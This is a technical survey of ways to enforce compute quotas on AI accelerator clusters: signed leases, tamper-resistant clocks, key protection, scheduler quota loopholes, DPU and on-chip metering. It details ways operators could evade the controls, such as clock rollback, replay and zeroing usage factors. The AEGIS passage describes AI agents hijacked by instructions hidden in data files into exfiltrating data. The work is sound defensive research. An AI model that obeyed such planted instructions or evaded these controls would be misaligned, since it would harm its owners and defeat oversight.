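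These figures assume that the three approvers fail independently. If they all use the same login system, or approve requests based on one AI assistant's summaries, a single compromise could yield all three signatures. The approvers need different equipment, and at least one of them should confirm the request with the team directly.

People can't approve every lease. If each accelerator needs a new lease every ten minutes, a cluster of 4,000 would need about 17.5 million leases in a 730-hour month. Instead, people can sign the monthly total, and an automated system can issue leases under it. Each device could then check both signatures and confirm that the leases it has received don't exceed its share of the approved total. Somebody who took over the automated system could use up the allocation faster within the month but couldn't exceed the total.

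The same idea extends to states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could require several countries' approval before a large training run. The proposal leaves open who sets the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

### What a lease has to contain

Petrie's licence contains an amount, a device ID, a serial number and a signature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the same defences against counterfeiting, reuse and copying. A licence for a team's monthly quota also needs the team's name and the quota's start and end dates.

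| Field | Attack it stops | What the device does |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Spending another team's allocation | Runs only that team's work under the lease |
| Device or group | Copying one lease to many accelerators | Compares the lease with an ID that nobody can change |
| Amount | Running without limit, or entering a negative number that faulty software reads as a huge one | Rejects implausible values, then counts down |
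| Start time | Spending next month's allowance together with this month's | Waits until that time |
| End time | Stockpiling leases to use after a revocation | Cancels whatever is left |
| Serial number | Replay, meaning presenting a used lease again | Rejects any number that is not above the last one used |
| Signature | Forging a lease or editing a genuine one | Checks it with the issuer's public key |

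If eight hosts share a lease for 1,000 accelerator-hours, but each receives a copy and counts separately, together they can use 8,000. To prevent this, either one device has to track the group's remaining hours and hand out portions, or the issuer has to divide the hours among the hosts beforehand.

Serial numbers require memory that survives a power cut and that nobody can reset to an earlier value. Petrie proposes using spare on-chip fuses, which a chip can burn but never restore, and guesses that a current chip might have tens or hundreds left. If each lease burned one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than 17 hours with ten-minute leases. In a 2025 paper, Petrie calculates that about 2,000 fuses would cover daily licences for five years, but that number would still be far too few for short leases.

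Alternatively, the device can generate a random number and accept only a lease that the issuer has signed for that number, which reverses the direction of the random challenge used in remote attestation. The device then needs no record of old leases. With 128-bit numbers, Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 1 in 10²⁵. The balance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so an operator gains nothing by cutting the power. An honest user also loses any unused balance when the power is cut, but the loss is small with ten-minute leases.

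### Why expiry needs a clock the operator cannot set

A lease's end time is useless if the device reads the time from the host's operating system. Whoever administers the host could keep a ten-minute lease running indefinitely by turning the clock back every nine minutes.

Counting work avoids part of this problem. Petrie's chip stops after a fixed number of clock cycles whatever the date, and an operator who slows the chip's clock also slows the work. But an idle chip keeps its unused cycles, so an operator could save them and use them weeks after a revocation. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after receiving attested evidence that the chip has used its earlier ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest building a real-time clock into the chip, so that a licence can lapse on a date. They leave to future research how to protect such a clock from an attacker who changes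 the temperature or interferes with the power supply.

*T-Lease* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) addresses expiry on ordinary servers where an attacker controls the operating system. Its program runs in an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor whose memory the operating system cannot read or alter, and reads a counter in the processor that ticks at a steady rate. The operating system can rewrite that counter, but only while it has interrupted the enclave.

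T-Lease therefore treats its clock as invalid after every interruption. The enclave writes a zero into a memory slot that the processor overwrites whenever an interruption occurs, so a nonzero value there shows that one has happened. The lease holder must then renew the lease before doing anything else. An attacker could also change the counter's speed. To detect this, the program times a few random-number instructions, whose duration does not depend on the processor's speed setting. Their timing varies naturally between 7,000 and 10,500 ticks, so an attacker can still distort the speed somewhat without detection. To stop an attacker from exploiting a pause just after the lease check, T-Lease combines the check and the resulting output in one hardware transaction, which the processor cancels if an interruption arrives.

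The design also requires the issuer's record of a lease to always outlast the holder's, so that the issuer doesn't give the same resource to someone else too early. The holder starts its countdown when it sends the request, so delaying the reply only shortens the lease. Trach and colleagues ran an automated check of every state of a small model of the system and found that the rule held with clocks running up to 50% fast or slow if the issuer's term was three times the holder's. For example, a ten-minute lease lasts twenty real minutes on a half-speed clock, while an issuer's clock that runs 50% fast advances by thirty. With ten-minute leases, a quota issuer facing an attacker who can skew clocks this much should wait thirty minutes by its own clock before reassigning a revoked team's hours, or twenty if it is sure its own clock is accurate.

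T-Lease is now hard to use as written because it depends on an Intel feature called TSX, which *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) classes as deprecated. The obvious substitute, the clock in the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip found in many servers, can be manipulated. The operating system relays the clock's readings and can delay them, and an attacker who owns the machine can configure the clock to run up to 32.5% fast or slow. At the slowest setting, a ten-minute lease would last almost fifteen minutes.

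Machines can also check one another's clocks. In Triad, enclaves on several hosts compare clocks after each interruption and consult a remote time server only if no peer answers. Bettinger and colleagues built their own version and attacked it. By delaying selected messages, one compromised host could make its own clock run slow or fast. Every machine adopted the fastest clock it heard from, so a single fast clock could push honest machines' clocks arbitrarily far ahead. In a cluster that leases compute, a host with a slow clock could exceed its compute allocation, while a fast clock would end everyone's leases early and stop honest work.

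*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that machines compare clocks but never copy them. A machine can give out the time only while its clock agrees with the time server and with enough of its peers, and it must recheck at least about every 1.5 seconds. In tests with three enclaves, one of them under attack, the attacked clock stayed within 130 microseconds of real time. The same kind of attack on Triad slowed the clock by 93 milliseconds every second, enough to stretch a ten-minute lease to eleven minutes.

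TriHaRd works only while the attacker controls fewer than half of the hosts. An attacker who has taken over the scheduler may well control all of them, and then the peers would have to be machines under separate management. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, trusted clock services inside protected hardware do not include secure synchronisation with outside time, and an untrusted operating system can delay network traffic even if it is encrypted. On newer processors, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect the clock of an entire virtual machine even from the software that hosts it, but the protected area contains much more code that could have flaws.

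A quota issuer can avoid some of these difficulties by never using a date. The device sends a random challenge, and the issuer's reply is valid for ten minutes after the challenge was sent. The device then only has to measure one short interval correctly. T-Lease relies on this simplification.

### One central ledger or amounts handed out in advance

An issuer could also keep every balance in one central ledger and require each device to request approval before each piece of work. A revocation would take effect at the next request, and a team could use its allowance on any free accelerator. But if the ledger became unreachable, the devices would have to stop or continue unchecked. If they continued, an operator could bypass the quota by unplugging a network cable.

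Issuing hours in advance keeps the cluster working through an outage but ties those hours to accelerators that may not use them. If the team with 60,000 accelerator-hours gets 15 on each of 4,000 accelerators and then runs its job on 500 of them, it can use only 7,500 hours. The issuer can't safely move the other 52,500, because a disconnected device might already have used its share. It has to wait for the leases to end or for attested evidence of what remains.

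Short leases are a compromise between the two. The issuer keeps the ledger and each device gets a few minutes' worth at a time, so little is stranded and a brief outage does no harm. (Meta's bandwidth contracts, which the section on network traffic covers, also leave enforcement to the hosts.)

### How much a revocation leaves

If the issuer revokes ten-minute leases on 4,000 accelerators at noon, in the worst case every accelerator has just renewed its lease and can run until 12:10. The cluster could then still use 4,000 × 10/60, or about 667, accelerator-hours. If renewals are spread evenly over time, the average accelerator has five minutes left and the total is about 333 accelerator-hours.

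In the worst case, the thief can use compute worth $2,000 to $2,700 after the revocation, at the cloud price of $3 to $4 an hour for an A100. On H100-class chips at 40% of peak, this amounts to about 10²¹ operations, a little over 1% of the European Commission's estimate for training a model with 3.8 billion parameters. These figures exclude whatever the thief used before anyone noticed.

Early renewal and slow clocks can both increase the figure. Devices need to renew slightly early so that work does not pause, and if each receives its next ten minutes with two minutes left on its current lease, the worst case becomes 800 accelerator-hours. Slow clocks make every lease last longer. The attack on Triad would raise the 667 accelerator-hours to about 735, a misconfigured TPM to nearly 990, and a clock running at half speed to 1,333.

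| Lease length | Accelerator-hours usable after revocation, worst case | Renewals per second | Longest outage that stops no accelerator, if all have just renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 67 | 67 | 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 667 | 6.7 | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 4,000 | 1.1 | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 96,000 | 0.05 | 1 day |

Lease renewals use little bandwidth. If each renewal takes 10 kilobytes, including an attestation report, one-minute leases for the whole cluster need about 5 Mbit/s, a tiny part of one 400 Gbit/s link. Traffic peaks after a power cut, when all 4,000 devices request leases at once, so the issuer's signing system needs spare capacity. The signing load is much higher if each chip needs many leases. Petrie's 2025 design divides each chip into thousands of small circuits that each require their own licence. With 1,000 circuits per chip, ten-minute leases would need about 6,700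 signatures a second, compared with 93 at the two licences per circuit per day that Petrie assumes.

Issuer outages waste much more compute. If the issuer is unreachable for an hour, a cluster with ten-minute leases stands idle for at least 50 minutes and wastes 3,333 accelerator-hours, five times the amount the revocation exposed. Jobs that stop without warning also lose progress. One such outage a month would waste 40,000 accelerator-hours a year. Day-long leases would avoid that loss but expose 96,000 accelerator-hours in a single revocation.

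Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriered storage devices as a fallback. That makes sense for stopping a smuggler from using thousands of chips for months, but a company worried about a stolen operator account would probably want shorter licences. It could soften the effect of an outage by slowing the chips instead of stopping them, and O'Gara and colleagues allow for reduced capacity when a licence runs out. If unrenewed accelerators ran at a tenth of full speed for one more day, an operator who deliberately cut the connection would gain at most the equivalent of 9,600 accelerator-hours. Emergency overrides are another remedy, covered in the section on responding to a breach.

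### Protecting the issuer's key

The 667-hour limit depends on the issuer's key staying secret. Anyone who steals the key can sign leases for any amount and any device, and the devices will accept them. On a cluster of 4,000 accelerators, the thief could authorise up to 2.9 million accelerator-hours a month until someone replaces the key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes using licences to pause AI development worldwide, describes forged licences as a key enforcement risk.

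Petrie (2025) recommends keeping the key in a hardware security module, a hardened device that produces signatures without revealing the key. This makes the key hard to copy, but anyone who can send the module commands can still obtain signatures. The module therefore needs its own limits, such as a maximum amount per lease and per day, as well as the rule that several independent parties must cooperate to use the key. Using a different key for each batch of chips limits the damage further. With eight batches of 500 accelerators, one stolen key would expose 365,000 accelerator-hours a month instead of 2.9 million.

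Recovery from a stolen signing key depends on where the devices keep the matching public key. In the 2024 design it is part of the firmware, so the chip maker can release an update with a new one, but a compromised operator would have no reason to install it. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the chip stop working unless it receives a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. Until the deadline, the stolen key would still work. An issuer could find out sooner whether a chip had been updated by requiring remote attestation of the new firmware version with every lease request, but a thief with the old key doesn't need to request leases.

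The 2025 design builds the public key permanently into the chip's circuits, so nobody can swap in a false key or replace the real one if the matching private key is compromised. If the chips require signatures from two of three keys, a thief who steals one private key can't forge a lease with it alone. But the stolen key stays valid for the life of the chips, and the thief needs only one of the other two.

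The issuer may be able to detect a stolen key from the serial numbers on leases. If the issuer's last lease to a device was number 43 and a forger uses number 44, the device will reject the issuer's own number 44. If the forger used a much higher number, the device would reject even more genuine leases. An honest user would report these rejections, but a dishonest operator would hide them, so the issuer should ask each device for an attested statement of the last number it accepted.

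Losing the key can be as damaging as having it stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy, chips with a permanent public key would never receive another valid licence. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another target. The chip maker's firmware-signing key needs the same care. Petrie points out that a thief could use it to make modified firmware look legitimate, and such firmware could leave out the lease check.

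### Offline licensing from 2024 to 2026

When Petrie published the firmware design in April 2024, the US already restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and officials had asked for technical ways to enforce the restrictions. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that the design could be deployed within a year. Public documents suggested that NVIDIA's H100 already had the main features needed: a check that firmware comes from the maker, protection against reinstalling old versions, and memory that is hard to rewrite. Petrie did not claim that the design would survive physical attacks on the chip.

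Later proposals added stronger hardware or wider purposes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that chips should need periodic authorisation from the compute provider. It presents firmware measures as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as perfect security. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing a separate processor into a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator. The processor could require a current licence only for certain computations, such as those above a set size. O'Gara and colleagues cite a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, through which Intel sells licences that unlock extra processor functions. This shows that signed licences can work as a product, although a customer who buys an extra function has less reason to attack the mechanism than a smuggler would.

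Two years after the firmware design, no chip appears to have the metering that these licences require. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning that it is plausible but has no working prototype. The paper repeats an earlier estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would come into use four years after that. Those figures do not directly contradict the 2024 estimate, which was for a simple version on existing chips.

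US legislation has focused on where chips are. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reported that the Chip Security Act initially called for location verification on exported chips within 180 days of becoming law. A House committee passed the bill 42–0 in March 2026, but accounts of that version conflict. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes location verification as mandatory, while ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not force companies to fit location tracking or remote shutdown. None of these accounts mentions usage licences. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders have since agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which still had to pass.

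An issuer who wanted to start now would therefore have to check leases in the host's software or on a DPU.

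## Enforcing a quota on each server

A lease check on each server would run at a lower level than clusters' existing quota features, which mainly decide whether a job may start. Most of those features do little once the job is running.

### How schedulers apply quotas today

Slurm keeps its limits in a database. *Resource Limits*, a page by Slurm's developer, SchedMD, describes caps on how many accelerators a team can use at once and on its total accelerator-minutes. Slurm doesn't enforce these caps until an administrator turns enforcement on. It then starts a team's new jobs while the team is below its cap on minutes, and kills the team's running jobs when the total reaches the cap. In an optional "safe" mode, Slurm starts a job only if the remaining allowance covers the full time requested, and lets that job finish even if an administrator lowers the limit in the meantime.

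In Kubernetes, an administrator sets a quota for each namespace, the part of the cluster that belongs to one team. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas*, the system rejects any request that would take the namespace over its limit, but changing the limit does not affect anything already created. The limit applies to the number of accelerators requested at the same time, not to hours of use, so a team limited to four could hold all four for a whole month and use 2,920 accelerator-hours.

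Kueue is an add-on that holds Kubernetes jobs in a queue until their team has enough quota. SageMaker HyperPod, Amazon's managed cluster service, installs Kueue to manage quotas, according to AWS's *Task governance setup*.

All of these quotas could leave expensive chips idle, so several tools let teams borrow idle ones. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how this works at Runway, a company that trains video-generation models. In its example, three teams have reserved 80, 40 and 32 GPUs but are using only 64, 24 and 0. A shared queue can borrow the 64 idle GPUs. When a team wants its GPUs back, Kueue stops the borrowers' jobs, starting with the lowest-priority ones.

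HyperPod follows the same pattern. In an AWS example, a team using 4 of its 5 quota units submits a job that needs 4 more and borrows 3 from another team. Since March 2026, teams have also been able to borrow capacity that belongs to no team (AWS, *SageMaker HyperPod now supports idle resource sharing for dynamic cluster utilization*, 2026). Administrators can cap the borrowing. In NVIDIA's larger example for its Run:ai scheduler, a team with 30 guaranteed GPUs runs a service on 10 of them and a training job on 60 more.

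In these tools a quota is often a guaranteed minimum, and the maximum is a separate setting. A cluster that needs a real limit has to turn borrowing off or cap it. Runway does this for its reserved queues but not for the shared one. Kafonek and Dorsey report that the whole arrangement raised GPU utilization by more than 20 percentage points. If forbidding all borrowing lowered utilization by 20 points on a cluster of 4,000 accelerators, the cluster would lose 584,000 accelerator-hours a month.

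### How scheduler quotas fail

Someone with a stolen user account (level 1) is mostly limited to the victim's allocation, but borrowing can make that allocation much larger. In Runway's example, a thief with access to the shared queue could use up to 64 idle GPUs without breaking any limit, or about 46,700 accelerator-hours in a month if nobody reclaimed them. In Slurm, a user limited to one accelerator of a particular model can also receive two of that model by requesting two GPUs without naming a model. SchedMD suggests a short script that rejects such requests.

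The scheduler also does not count programs that an administrator starts directly on a host (level 2), sometimes for innocent reasons. Kafonek and Dorsey list debugging tools and system components among the programs whose GPU use Kueue does not count. When one of these occupies a GPU that Kueue counts as free, Kueue admits a job that then cannot start. On a busy cluster, such failures can reveal uncounted use, but a thief who used only idle accelerators would not cause them.

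At level 3, the adversary can change the scheduler's settings. In Slurm, a multiplier called the usage factor adjusts how much of a job's time counts towards the limit. With the factor at 0, a job that takes 1,280 accelerator-hours adds nothing to the team's total. The job can still appear in the history, so an auditor looking for missing records would find none. On HyperPod, anyone with the right permission can raise a team's allocation with a single update command, described in AWS's *Allocating compute quota in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod task governance*.

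Adversaries at levels 4 and 5 control the machines that run the scheduler, so its quota cannot stop them. These tools are meant for fair sharing, and none of the documents claims that they would withstand a hostile administrator.

### Four places to enforce a limit on the server

The table lists four enforcement points, starting with the one that relies least on the host's operating system. This order is an inference from how each one works, since none of the sources compares them.

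| Enforcement point | What it can measure | What it can stop | Who can disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program in the host's operating system | Which programs are using each accelerator, according to the driver | Any program on the host | Any administrator of the host |
| The same program, with attestation of the host's software | The same | The same, and the issuer can refuse leases to an altered host | Someone who exploits a flaw in the software after it has passed the check |
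| Meter in an enclave on the host's processor | Work done inside the enclave | Only work inside the enclave | A host administrator can pause it but not forge its reports |
| DPU managed from a separate network | Traffic to and from the server | Traffic that passes through the DPU | Whoever administers the DPUs, or anyone who can give the host another connection |

### A program in the host's operating system

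A program with administrative rights can enforce a lease without new hardware. It can query the accelerator's driver for the processes using each chip and end any that the lease does not cover. On Linux, it can also prevent a process from opening the accelerator.

This design fails against anyone with administrative rights on the host, which at level 3 usually includes whoever controls the scheduler. It helps only if the cluster restricts the scheduler's helper program to starting and stopping jobs.

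Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built a host program of this general kind, called AEGIS, for AI agents on Slurm clusters. (They are not the group behind the D-PIN unit.) They are concerned with an agent that reads malicious instructions hidden in a data file and then uses its owner's valid credentials to send out confidential data.

Each agent gets a signed profile that lists the files it may open, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may run, and limits on its data volume, memory and running time. A monitoring program on every host records six kinds of request to the operating system: opening, reading and writing files, connecting to a network address, sending data and launching a program. By default, it signs a report every second and sends it to a central verifier, which compares the report with the agent's profile.

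AEGIS bases its response on how serious the violation is. For a minor one, it throttles the agent's processor time and memory. The next steps are withdrawing access to shared files, suspending the Slurm job, and finally terminating the job and revoking the agent's credentials.

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on one server with 256 processor cores. They ran four attacks three times each, and AEGIS detected all twelve runs, typically after half a second. The delay was half a second because the attacks began halfway through each one-second interval. With a ten-second interval, detection took five seconds. Typically, between 50 and 519 bytes got out before detection. In a separate simulated comparison, none of four simpler defences caught more than two of the four attacks.

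The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's capacity. In worst-case tests that only opened or read files, the monitoring slowed those operations by 24% and 28%.

AEGIS raised no false alarms in six ordinary workflows, but these contained only 42 actions. Even if each action counted as an independent test, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7% per action. The measurements also cover detection but not how long Slurm takes to suspend or kill a job, which matters as much for a quota.

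None of the four attacks involved stealing compute, and none of the six monitored requests measures accelerator use. AEGIS could detect a program opening an accelerator, since Linux presents the chip as a kind of file. But the program then usually submits work by writing directly to memory shared with the accelerator, which involves none of the six requests. A time limit in the profile would indirectly cap the accelerator-hours an agent reserves. The mildest response throttles only the processor and memory, so it might have little effect on a job that runs mostly on the accelerator.

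AEGIS might still catch a cryptocurrency miner like the one in the ROME case, because a miner has to contact an outside server that would not be in the profile. But it protects only at level 1. Li and colleagues assume that the operating system kernel, the monitoring program and the scheduler are trustworthy, and AEGIS relies on Slurm to carry out its responses.

### Attesting the host's software

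AEGIS attests what an AI agent does, and it could be combined with remote attestation, which covers the software on the machine. The host's TPM can supply the software fingerprints, and the quota issuer would add the quota program to the list it checks before granting a lease.

This would catch an administrator who installed a modified quota program, but it would miss one who logged in and stopped the genuine program, because no file would have changed. The approved configuration therefore must not give administrators a general-purpose login, so they would have to repair a faulty host by restarting it from an approved image. That is a real inconvenience on a large cluster, where hardware fails every day.

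Updates also cause problems, because each new kernel version has new fingerprints. If the issuer is slow to approve them, hosts must either keep running old software or lose their leases.

Startup attestation also gives little assurance about what happens later. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running kernel can interfere with the quota program without changing anything the TPM recorded. Li and colleagues cite earlier arguments that attestation should cover how a system behaves while it runs as well as how it started. On a locked-down host, an attacker needs a working exploit, not just an administrator's password. That requirement would stop many thieves but probably not the state-level attackers in the SL5 standard.

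### A meter in an enclave

An enclave protects a meter from the operating system. *S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018) uses one to meter function-as-a-service, a type of cloud computing in which a customer uploads a small program and pays only for the time it runs. The cloud provider might overstate that time, and the customer's program might tamper with the meter to understate it. S-FaaS therefore runs both the meter and the program inside an Intel SGX enclave and confines the program to a restricted environment there.

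The meter uses two threads, or streams of instructions, on the same processor core. One runs the customer's program while the other repeats a loop that takes a known number of processor cycles, adding one tick each time. Before each tick, the timing thread checks a marker in the memory slot that T-Lease later used to detect interruptions. If the operating system pauses the program, the marker disappears and the thread does not count that tick. When the program ends, the enclave signs a report of how much time, memory and network traffic the program used.

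Attesting a new enclave for every short program would be impractical for a customer, so S-FaaS has one enclave that gives signing keys only to meters running the approved code. The customer attests that enclave once and can then trust any report signed with those keys. A quota issuer could use the same arrangement to avoid attesting every job separately.

Alder and colleagues ran five standard JavaScript programs ten times each on a desktop-class Intel processor. Compared with running in an enclave without the meter, the programs took 5.3% longer on average, or 6.3% longer with encryption and a signed receipt. One program took 9.4% longer with all features on. The meter also occupies a thread that could otherwise do useful work.

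S-FaaS is designed never to overstate the time, because it mainly guards against providers that want to overcharge. If the provider interrupts the timing thread, some ticks are lost and the bill is smaller, which Alder and colleagues consider harmless. But a compromised operator under a quota would want to understate usage. By letting the timing thread run only a tenth of the time, the operator could make a job appear about ten times smaller. A quota meter would instead need to prevent the program from continuing unless the clock was advancing.

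The bigger gap is that S-FaaS measures only the processor. A program in an enclave has to call software outside the enclave to use an accelerator, and S-FaaS pauses its clock during those calls. A job that kept eight accelerators busy for 20 hours could therefore appear as a few minutes of processor time. An enclave also has no control over other programs on the host, so an operator could run work outside it. The enclave could enforce a quota only if the accelerators themselves rejected work from any other source.

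### A DPU managed from a separate network

A DPU sits between the host and the network, so it can enforce a limit without relying on the host's operating system. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN DPU Service* (2025), a deployment guide for its BlueField-3 DPUs, treats the host as untrusted. The DPU appears to the host as an ordinary network card, and the host cannot access its settings. Administrators manage each DPU over a separate network, through the DPU's own BMC. In the guide's example, four servers connect to the network only through their DPUs, which keep the traffic of two networks separate.

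A similar arrangement could enforce quotas, though the guide does not cover them. The DPU would check a lease and block the server's connections to storage and other servers when the lease ran out. A training job that spans many servers would then stall almost immediately.

The DPU cannot see work that stays inside the server or stop it by blocking the network. Eight H100s at 40% of peak perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, one disconnected server would take about nine months to train the European Commission's example model with 3.8 billion parameters. By the Commission's second formula, the training data would be roughly 3.3 trillion tokens, or 13 terabytes at 4 bytes a token, which can fit on the disks of a large AI server. A DPU could therefore prevent a thief from combining hundreds of servers into one large run, but it would hardly hinder a thief who had copied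 the data beforehand and was willing to use one server.

The DPU also has to control every route out of the server. AI servers often have several network cards, and NVLink can connect accelerators in different servers of the same rack, bypassing the DPUs. An operator with physical access could add a cable or another card. Inspecting the wiring, or having the switches reject unknown devices, would make that harder.

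Whoever administers the DPUs can turn the limit off. NVIDIA's guide requires the same administrator password on the BMC of every DPU that the system manages. On a cluster with 500 hosts, one stolen password would give control of 500 enforcement points. The guide describes an example installation. A site using DPUs for quotas would want a separate credential for each DPU, and would want them administered by staff who do not administer the hosts. With separate staff, however, a network fault at night would need two teams to fix it.

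### When a server loses contact with the issuer

An enforcement point "fails closed" if it stops work when something goes wrong, and "fails open" if it lets work continue. Slurm's safe mode and Kubernetes let running jobs continue when an administrator tightens a quota, and Kafonek and Dorsey found that Kueue generally does too.

A quota must fail closed to withstand a dishonest operator, so a device that loses contact with the issuer should use up its lease and then stop. But this lets a saboteur halt the whole cluster by blocking the issuer's messages.

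The enforcement points also differ in what happens when they crash. If a quota program in the operating system crashes, the other programs on the host keep running, so the quota fails open unless something else stops them. If a DPU crashes, it cuts off the server's network, so it fails closed except for local work. If a meter in an enclave crashes, the program inside the enclave stops too, but the rest of the host keeps running.

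Making the host program fail closed would cause extra interruptions. A job on 1,000 accelerators uses 125 hosts, and a failure on any one of them usually stops the whole job. If the quota program on each host failed once a year, the job would stop about every three days. With hourly checkpoints, each stop would waste 500 accelerator-hours on average, or 62,500 a year, which is 0.7% of the job's compute. The program could avoid much of this loss by restarting and recovering its balance before the lease ends.

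Stopping a job cleanly also takes time. At Runway, 20 to 30 minutes can pass between Kueue starting to stop the borrowers' jobs and the owner's job running, though part of that time goes to starting the new job. If enforcement on a 4,000-accelerator cluster took that long after the leases expired, jobs could use another 1,333 to 2,000 accelerator-hours, two to three times the 667 they could use during ten-minute leases. A fixed two-minute grace period would add only 133, but jobs would need to save their progress often enough for two minutes' warning to be sufficient.

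A service that customers rely on may need to survive an outage of several hours, while a training job can usually restart from a checkpoint. So the issuer could give day-long leases to 100 accelerators that run such services and ten-minute leases to the other 3,900. The worst case after a revocation would then be 3,050 accelerator-hours, compared with 96,000 if every lease lasted a day.

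## Metering inside the accelerator

A DPU cannot measure work that never leaves the server, and a program in the host's operating system reports only what the host's administrator allows. The accelerator does the arithmetic, so a meter inside it could count the work that these two methods miss. Accelerators already keep many of the necessary counts, but their makers did not design the counters to resist tampering by the machine's operator.

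### What accelerators already count

According to Ansari, NVIDIA's H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power draw, and traffic over both NVLink and PCIe, the connection to the host's processor. Engineers use such counters to diagnose slow programs. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point for a meter, because they are already built into the chip. They are also the weakest option against an adversary, because firmware interfaces give access to them.

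Such counters also typically show activity only since the last reset, so a restart can erase earlier usage from the count even when the counters work correctly. Suppose an operator runs eight accelerators continuously for 30 days and restarts them one day before an inspection. If the counters return to zero, the inspector reads 192 accelerator-hours instead of the true 5,760.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider other evidence a meter could use: the contents of the accelerator's memory, the programs the host sends it, traffic between accelerators, and power draw. They regard power draw as difficult to falsify without physical changes to the machine. If a meter combined several of these sources, an operator would have to falsify all of them consistently to deceive it.

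### What a secure meter needs

The requirements below follow from the ways an operator could cheat, and no accelerator on the market appears to meet all of them.

The meter must store its total in memory that keeps its contents without power and that only the meter can write. The total must only be able to increase, and the counter must be large enough not to overflow. On a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a 64-bit operation counter would return to zero after about five hours. Petrie and Aarne allow 96 bits for each operation count, which would last more than two million years at that rate.

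If the meter saves its total every ten minutes, an operator can keep work from being counted by cutting the power after nine minutes each time. The meter should therefore add the next ten minutes to the saved total before it allows the work. An honest user then loses at most ten minutes of quota in a power cut. Saving every ten minutes for five years takes about 263,000 writes. Flash memory cells typically wear out after 10,000 to 100,000 writes, so the meter has to spread the writes over many cells.

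The chip must sign each reading with a key that never leaves it. The signed message has to include the metered total, the chip's identity, the firmware version and, as in remote attestation, a fresh random number from the verifier. Without the chip's identity, an operator could submit an idle chip's reading in place of a busy chip's.

Firmware updates have to preserve the meter's running total, and the chip has to reject unsigned or outdated firmware. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which the attacker loads altered firmware and disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the moment of the signature check, which can make the check pass. Repeating the check several times and comparing the results is a common defence.

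When a chip fails, its usage total is lost, and the quota issuer has only the last signed reading. The safe rule is to charge the quota for full use from that reading until the chip is replaced, so that a dishonest operator would gain nothing by destroying a chip. The rule would also charge an honest operator for some hours when the chip did not work, up to 24 before a missed daily reading reveals the failure and then however long the replacement takes.

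### What confidential computing proves

Confidential computing is the closest thing to this that customers can buy. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators it works together with Intel's TDX, which keeps a whole virtual machine in encrypted memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the combination prevents the operator from reading the prompts, the answers, the model's weights or its intermediate results on the main processor, on the links or in the accelerator's memory.

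A remote customer checks two signed statements before trusting the machine. One comes from the Intel processor and covers the software loaded into the virtual machine at launch. The other comes from the accelerator and covers its own state. The accelerator releases the session keys only after these checks succeed.

Both statements describe the start of a session and do not record use. The same evidence would be valid whether the session lasted a minute or a month. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for NVIDIA, write in *WarpGuard* that GPU attestation is limited to checks at load time and gives no guarantees about what happens while a program runs. They list ways to change a computation without altering any approved file, such as launching a different approved program or changing the number of threads. Under a quota, either change could multiply the work while the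 attested software stayed the same.

WarpGuard records which GPU programs an application launches, their settings, and the path each one takes through its code. This is much closer to a usage record. However, the prototype runs on a small NVIDIA board for robots, and its security depends on the operating system and drivers being uncompromised, so a hostile administrator (level 2) could defeat it.

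Confidential mode can make metering harder because it hides some detail from honest auditors as well as dishonest operators. Asad and Grunseid report that it disables detailed profiling of GPU programs and restricts fine-grained timers, because either could leak protected data. They could still record power draw and the percentage of time the GPU was busy, but busy time is a poor measure of work.

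A quota issuer could run its own metering program inside the protected virtual machine and use hardware attestation to verify it. Petrie and Aarne mention that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are using this approach to build signed records of how developers trained a model. The records are hard to forge, but like the metering program, they would miss any work that an operator ran outside the protected machine.

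### The cost on Blackwell accelerators

Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on one server with eight B200 accelerators, once in confidential mode and once without it. Both runs used the same accelerators, disks and model files, so only the accelerators' mode and the protected virtual machine differed. They rebooted between runs because leftover state had affected an early test, which showed a 16% slowdown for a workload whose real slowdown was 2%.

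| Workload | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One accelerator answering requests, adapted software | Under 1% |
| One accelerator answering requests, unmodified software | 34% to 39% |
| Four accelerators serving one large model | 1.5% |
| Eight accelerators serving the same model, typical answers | About 3% |
| Eight accelerators serving the same model, short answers | About 14% |
| Eight accelerators training, 16-bit arithmetic | 11% to 13% |
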